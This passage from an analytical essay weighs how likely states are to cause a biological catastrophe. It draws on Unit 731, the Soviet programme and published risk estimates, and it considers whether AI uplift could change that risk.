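Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to calculate the risk, using Japan's attacks as data. They divided 18 cases by 85 years, which gave a chance of about 20 per cent a year that some state would use a biological weapon. They cut this to 10 per cent because many of the cases occurred during wars between great powers, which are rare.

To estimate how much harm an attack does, they then used records of Japan's attacks on Chinese towns. The mean was 330 casualties, and one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. They also used two anthrax outbreaks that some people alleged were unnatural, one with at least 66 deaths and the other with more than 17,000 cases. From these they settled on a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills tens to thousands of people, and a 1 per cent chance each year of one that kills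 thousands or tens of thousands.

These numbers are rough, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit. They mix casualties, cases and deaths, and the 30,000 is uncertain because it is hard to tell which wartime epidemics an attack caused. But the mean of 330 is at least believable compared with the 106 named dead at Ningbo.

There are no past human extinctions to count, so one estimate of the risk uses the sizes of wars instead. Wars appear to follow a power law, in which the chance of a war at least as large as a given size falls by the same factor each time the size goes up tenfold. With an exponent of 0.41, taken from earlier research, a war that kills ten times as many people is about 2.6 times rarer. Most wars are fairly small, but a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. Ord argues that if biological attacks follow the same pattern, an average of past attacks will probably understate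 the danger.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The share of wars that kill more than 5 billion people is 5,000,000,000 to the power of −0.41, or about 1 in 10,000.
2. A new war begins about every two years, judging by the 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. That makes the yearly chance of such a war about 1 in 20,000.
3. Biological weapons cause the deaths in 10 per cent of these cases, which gives 1 in 200,000.
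4. Ten per cent of those end in extinction, which gives 1 in 2 million a year, or 5 in 10 million.

Over a century this comes to about 1 in 20,000. The first step extrapolates the formula far beyond any past war, since none has killed even a fiftieth of 5 billion people. Both 10 per cent figures are guesses.

Biological weapons enter this calculation only at the third step, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie justify their 10 per cent by pointing out that states used such weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War. Unit 731 is part of the support for that rough guess, but the calculation doesn't use the casualties from Japan's attacks. Those casualties would be little help in estimating the risk of extinction anyway, since the worst outbreak in the Japanese data would have to be more than 160,000 times larger to kill 5 billion people.

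### Why the estimates differ so much

Ord's 1 in 30 is more than 600 times higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 20,000, but their figure covers only extinction through biological warfare. Ord's also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by small groups, and it counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used a similar power law to estimate the risk from terrorist attacks. For another estimate, they took a published figure for the chance that risky laboratory research would start a pandemic, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would threaten humanity's existence. They also cited an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2 per cent. In its guide, 80,000 Hours prefers the results of a forecasting tournament, in which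 experts and practised forecasters disagreed widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from wars | Extinction through biological warfare, per century | 1 in 20,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from terrorism | Extinction through a terrorist attack, per century | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from laboratory research | Extinction-level catastrophe through accident or misuse, per century | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
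| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Extinction through an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Forecasting tournament | Extinction through a biological event by 2100 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe through an engineered pandemic, next century | 1 in 30 |

The low estimates mostly extrapolate from the past, while the high ones mostly rest on people's judgement about the future. Even if biological weapons caused all the deaths in every war that killed 5 billion people, and every such war ended in extinction, the power law would imply an extinction risk of only 1 in 200 per century. Anyone who believes Ord's figure must therefore expect technology to raise the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think it may. They say their models leave out the main source of future risk, which is that advanced weapons could become much easier to build.

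They also argue that even a 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction is worth acting on. They suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would reduce the risk by 1 per cent. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would mean the loss of about 16 million billion years of life, which they round down to 10 million billion. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, the spending would then save a year of life for about $50. This result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. With future lives discounted at 5 per cent a year, the cost rises to about $500,000, which is much worse value than ordinary healthcare.

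### When a programme outruns its strategy

Governments have an obvious reason to avoid highly contagious weapons, which may spread back to their own people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this a strong argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. By then he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1 to 3 per cent, an estimate that covers more than the 2017 one for biological warfare.

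Snyder-Beattie notes that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox despite the risk of infecting its own side. Soviet planners may have wanted a weapon to retaliate with after a nuclear attack, when they would have had less to lose. Snyder-Beattie also argues that weapons programmes "get bureaucratic interests of their own". Their scientists want funding and compete to produce the nastiest weapon they can, whether or not it has any military use.

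The Soviet programme after 1972 is the main example. Snyder-Beattie estimates that it involved tens of thousands of scientists, well above Ord's 9,000, and thinks it may have taken up to 1 per cent of the defence budget. Many of its own staff did not know its purpose. At one large institute, most researchers believed they were protecting people from plague, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons. A government that organises work this way can recruit scientists who would never knowingly build a weapon, and few people know enough to object.

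Ishii's unit fits this pattern well in some ways. Ishii wanted biological weapons before the army did, and he kept his sponsors interested by overstating what his field trials had achieved. The clearest sign came after the 1942 campaign, when the general staff lost confidence in the weapons but kept the programme open.

The comparison with the Soviet programme is weaker in other ways. Japan was fighting a war in China and expected another with the Soviet Union, so the army had a use in mind for Ishii's weapons. Its leaders approved each expansion, and after 1942 they asked for a weapon that would spare their own troops, a sensible military demand. If Harris is right about the films that recruiters showed, Unit 731 also didn't hide its purpose from its scientists, as the Soviet institute did. In its early years, the programme owed more to one persuasive officer than to a large bureaucracy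 defending its budget.

In an essay in NTI's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane write that bureaucratic forces can drive the development of biological weapons even when political leaders have not made it a goal. They also list more deliberate motives, such as fear of a rival's research, the hope of an untraceable covert attack, and the wish for a deterrent cheaper than nuclear weapons. They do not think most governments would want a global catastrophe, and they worry more about a pathogen that escapes or an attack that spreads further than its planners intended.

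In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to Covid-19, says the scenario that worries him most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program". An argument based on accidental release is stronger because it only requires a government to build the weapon, which many have done, and not to use it on purpose.

In the Soviet programme, a smallpox test in 1971 accidentally infected ten people and killed three, and an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66. Unit 731's weapons also made Japanese troops ill in 1942. If the Montana State University essay is right, infected rats from the ruins of Pingfang killed far more people after the war than the number of victims researchers have been able to name from any of the unit's deliberate attacks.

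## Objections to the inference, and whether AI changes the answer

A government can spend heavily on biological weapons for decades without getting one that its generals would want to use. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord gives this too little weight. Ord mentions the Soviet programme's thousands of scientists, huge stockpiles and fatal accidents, but doesn't say how far the programme fell short of its aims.

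### Whether the weapons worked

Thorstad quotes an expert on biological weapons who had studied the Soviet programme. The expert said the Soviets made some progress in twenty years but never had a weapon that would change the result of a war, or even of a battle, compared with the arms they already had. Japan's experience was much the same, and after the 1942 campaign even the general staff lost faith in Ishii's weapons.

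The expert was judging by the Soviet programme's civilian side, and cautioned that nobody fully knows what the programme did. The main military laboratories are still closed to outsiders, according to the US State Department (2025). A weapon can also be very dangerous even if it is useless to a general. Generals want a weapon that they can aim and that takes effect on time. A disease that spreads out of control meets neither requirement, and could kill far more people than one that stays where the army puts it.

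Thorstad also argues that a pathogen capable of ending humanity would be extremely difficult to engineer, and that Ord never shows anyone is likely to manage it. Ord accepts that the great plagues, which killed a quarter to a half of the people in the regions they struck, did not bring down civilisation across Europe. Another critic of Ord's book calculated that, if 7,000 survivors are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999 per cent of the world's population to bring about extinction. A permanent collapse, which Ord also counts as an existential catastrophe, might require fewer deaths, but nobody knows how many fewer.

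Thorstad also cites a thousand-page study of risky virus research that the US government commissioned in 2014. It did not discuss existential risk, and its worst modelled outcome was 80 million casualties. That counts against Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, but it gives little reassurance about what a state weapon might do.

A reader of Thorstad's essay replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that nobody can yet have evidence about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. This is fair, and it applies to governments as well. But the more the danger depends on future science, the less anyone can learn about it from Pingfang or the Soviet laboratories, beyond the fact that governments have been willing to try to develop biological weapons.

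### Whether a government would use them

Even a working biological weapon might stay in storage, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Thorstad adds that states already have a much more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons. The critic who calculated the death toll for extinction went further, arguing that nuclear weapons deter because a test proves that a country has them, everyone knows what they do, and there is no practical defence. A new pathogen has none of these advantages. To prove that it had such a pathogen, a government would have to reveal enough for its enemies to start work on countermeasures.

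Snyder-Beattie answers by citing the Soviet investment in smallpox, which he told 80,000 Hours may have been "somewhat irrational". The Soviet case also answers the point about nuclear weapons well, since Moscow built biological weapons despite having thousands of warheads. It gives less support to Ord's suggestion that a government might want such a weapon as a deterrent. The Soviet programme broke a treaty and Moscow kept it secret, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. The secrecy fits better with the purpose Snyder-Beattie suggests, which is retaliation after a nuclear attack.

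In an online discussion of Ord's book, a critic argued that no government would gain from a disease that kills indiscriminately, so few were likely to put much effort into making one. A reader with a background in biosecurity replied that the Soviet Union had put enormous effort into such weapons, including some meant to spread widely and kill civilians in large numbers. The reader thought it did not matter whether this was rational, because any estimate of the risk has to account for what states have actually done.

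That answer is convincing about building the weapons, but less so about using them. An unwise programme wastes a government's money, but releasing the weapons unwisely could kill much of its own population. The Soviet Union never used its smallpox in war.

The danger of rebound did not stop Japan from using biological weapons. Its army had already lost at least one man to its own typhoid at Nomonhan when it launched the 1942 attacks, which made thousands of its soldiers ill. The danger did change what the army wanted afterwards. The general staff could learn from this mistake because the outbreaks did not cripple the army, but a government that made the same mistake with a pandemic disease might not get the chance to correct it.

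### What the Japanese army was trying to do

Unit 731 served an army that was trying to conquer China and keep the territory it took. The unit attacked particular cities, a river and the countryside along a line of retreat. As far as anyone knows, neither Ishii nor his sponsors wanted a disease that would spread around the world. Unit 731 is therefore good evidence that a government will spread disease among civilians for military advantage, but it is no evidence that a government would want to end humanity.

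But a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. The men who attacked Ningbo wanted a local result and tried to get it by starting an epidemic they had no means of stopping. The city contained it. An army with equally limited aims and a more contagious disease could do much greater harm.

According to this reply, the danger is recklessness rather than a wish to destroy. Japan's record supports that well, but the reply is less convincing about extinction, because an army with a local aim has no use for a disease that could kill everyone and has good reason to avoid one.

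### The governments that gave them up

Britain abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, after acquiring nuclear weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, ordered the military to dispose of its stocks and limited further work to defence. One reason Nixon gave was that the weapons' effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable, so the fear of rebound clearly does influence governments. Neither country had lost a war, and the treaty banning the weapons, which Britain proposed, came later.

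These decisions count against the view that a state able to build biological weapons will keep them. They are slightly weaker evidence because both countries had nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it kept its biological programme going for more than two decades after Nixon's decision. The American renunciation was also incomplete, since a Senate inquiry found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite the president's order.

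Restraint by most governments makes a catastrophe less likely, but a single government could still cause a pandemic. The British and American decisions are better evidence of what a typical nuclear power will do than of what the least cautious state on the list will do.

### Whether AI could supply the missing skill

If Ishii and the Soviet scientists failed because they didn't know enough, an AI system that supplies the knowledge could let a willing government succeed. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without one.

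Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in January 2026 that tests of how much AI helps people make biological weapons had concentrated on the wrong people. Moulange and his co-authors had compared five kinds of actor, from lone novices to highly capable groups, and concluded that AI helps those in the middle of the range most. Novices make so many mistakes that they may fail even with good advice, and the most capable groups need little advice.

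Wiblin pictured the chance of success rising with expertise along an S-shaped curve. AI in effect moves everyone to the right, which raises the chance of success most where the curve is steepest. On the standard logistic curve, the gain from a small increase in expertise is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without AI. Someone with a 50 per cent chance gains about five times as much as someone with a 5 or 95 per cent chance.

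Where a state programme falls on the curve depends on what it is trying to make. A large programme can already produce the kinds of weapons armies stockpiled in the twentieth century, so AI would add little. Wiblin suggested that for something no laboratory has ever made, a state programme might be the only actor close enough to success for AI to make a difference. Moulange also thinks AI could help states do greater harm than they have managed before. If they are right, AI matters most to large state programmes when they attempt the most extreme weapons, for which there is the least historical evidence. A smaller or poorer programme might be in the middle of the curve even for older weapons.

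Most of the evidence comes from written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong, experts scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Teams of experts scored about 40 per cent, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. Moulange thinks this refutes the claim that practical know-how will always be a barrier, but he accepts that the test cannot measure manual skill.

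That skill seems to matter a good deal, at least for beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked on five tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The main workflow was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

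Governments employ trained scientists, so trials with experts are more relevant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several with PhD-level biologists. According to Wiblin's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them little and Claude 4 Opus helped them a meaningful amount, while Claude 4.5 Opus came close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance. In a later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario from an attacker's side. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists with laboratory work, which would be the most useful evidence about a state programme.

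In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, but not enough to cross its threshold for novel weapons. That threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, but noted that the result may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of the biological and chemical risks.

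The safeguards on commercial models may not matter much to a government. Moulange says most specialised AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download and modify.

Another reason to doubt that skill is the missing ingredient is that the Soviet Union had thousands of trained scientists and still, by the expert's account, got no weapon that would win a battle. Part of the trouble was probably that diseases act slowly and don't stay where an army wants them. More expertise would help with that only if it made the diseases easier to control.

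In *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers say they think states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. They write that AI might in theory allow more precise effects, which would "dramatically alter states' incentives". But they call this speculative and say that scientists may never solve the technical problems.

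Their argument about AI is a reply to the rebound objection as well as to Thorstad's. It also fits Japan better than most arguments about catastrophe do, because after 1942 the general staff asked for a weapon that would spare Japanese troops. But a weapon that an army can confine to its enemy is less likely to threaten all of humanity. AI could therefore make state use more likely without making extinction much more likely, unless governments also used it to make diseases more contagious and lethal, a possibility Drexel and Withers also mention.

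### Which governments stand accused today

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Its findings on Iran and China are weaker.

| Country | American finding | What the government has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme that grew out of the Soviet one, in violation of the convention | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
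| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in violation of the convention | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to develop biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes | No biodefence programme, only some defensive studies |
| China | Does military research that raises concerns, and had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s | Annual declarations that have never mentioned an offensive programme |

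Wiblin's summary of the Moulange interview lists Iran with Russia and North Korea as actively pursuing biological weapons. That goes further than the State Department, which says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep the option open.

Russia has rejected such reports before. In April 2021 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed that year's edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. She was criticizing the whole report, not its biological findings in particular.

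The accusations deserve some weight, but an outsider cannot check most of them. The published report describes building work at a former Soviet virology centre and gaps in Russia's declarations. Both are suspicious, but they fall well short of proof. In 2003 the United States accused Iraq of having biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles. If the Americans are right this time, two nuclear powers, Russia and North Korea, also want biological weapons, which would be further evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons make biological ones unnecessary.

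Of these four countries, the report mentions AI only for China, which it says could probably use publicly available tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons.

More recently, in February 2026, five European governments accused Russia of killing the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin found in frogs (FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost* (2026)). They called the toxin a chemical weapon, and poisoning one prisoner is weak evidence about whether a government would start an epidemic.

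### Which history writers on AI draw on

In their summary and introduction, Drexel and Withers use the Soviet programme as their main example of a dangerous state and do not mention Unit 731. Snyder-Beattie also begins with the Soviet Union. Moulange cites Soviet scientists who believed they were working on vaccines, and he cites Bruce Ivins, the American anthrax expert suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, as an example of a skilled individual.

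Writers on catastrophic risk who mention Unit 731 do so for different purposes. The 80,000 Hours guide lists it among past attacks and programmes and gives a rough death toll, so it serves mainly as an example of harm. Ord uses Japan to show how banning a weapon can draw attention to it. Neither offers the unit as evidence of what a modern programme could achieve. This handful of works is too small to establish how writers on AI policy usually treat the unit.

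Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult active from 1984 to 1995, as perhaps the best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity. Ord says it had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people with nerve agents and injured thousands, but tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad says Ord is wrong about the cult's aim, and that the research on Aum makes this clear.

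Whatever its aims, Aum is a natural example for anyone worried about AI. CNAS considers help for non-state groups the most pressing biological risk from AI, and Aum had recruits and the intent to kill but could not make its biological weapon work. Ishii, by contrast, had an army's money, thousands of staff and a steady supply of prisoners.
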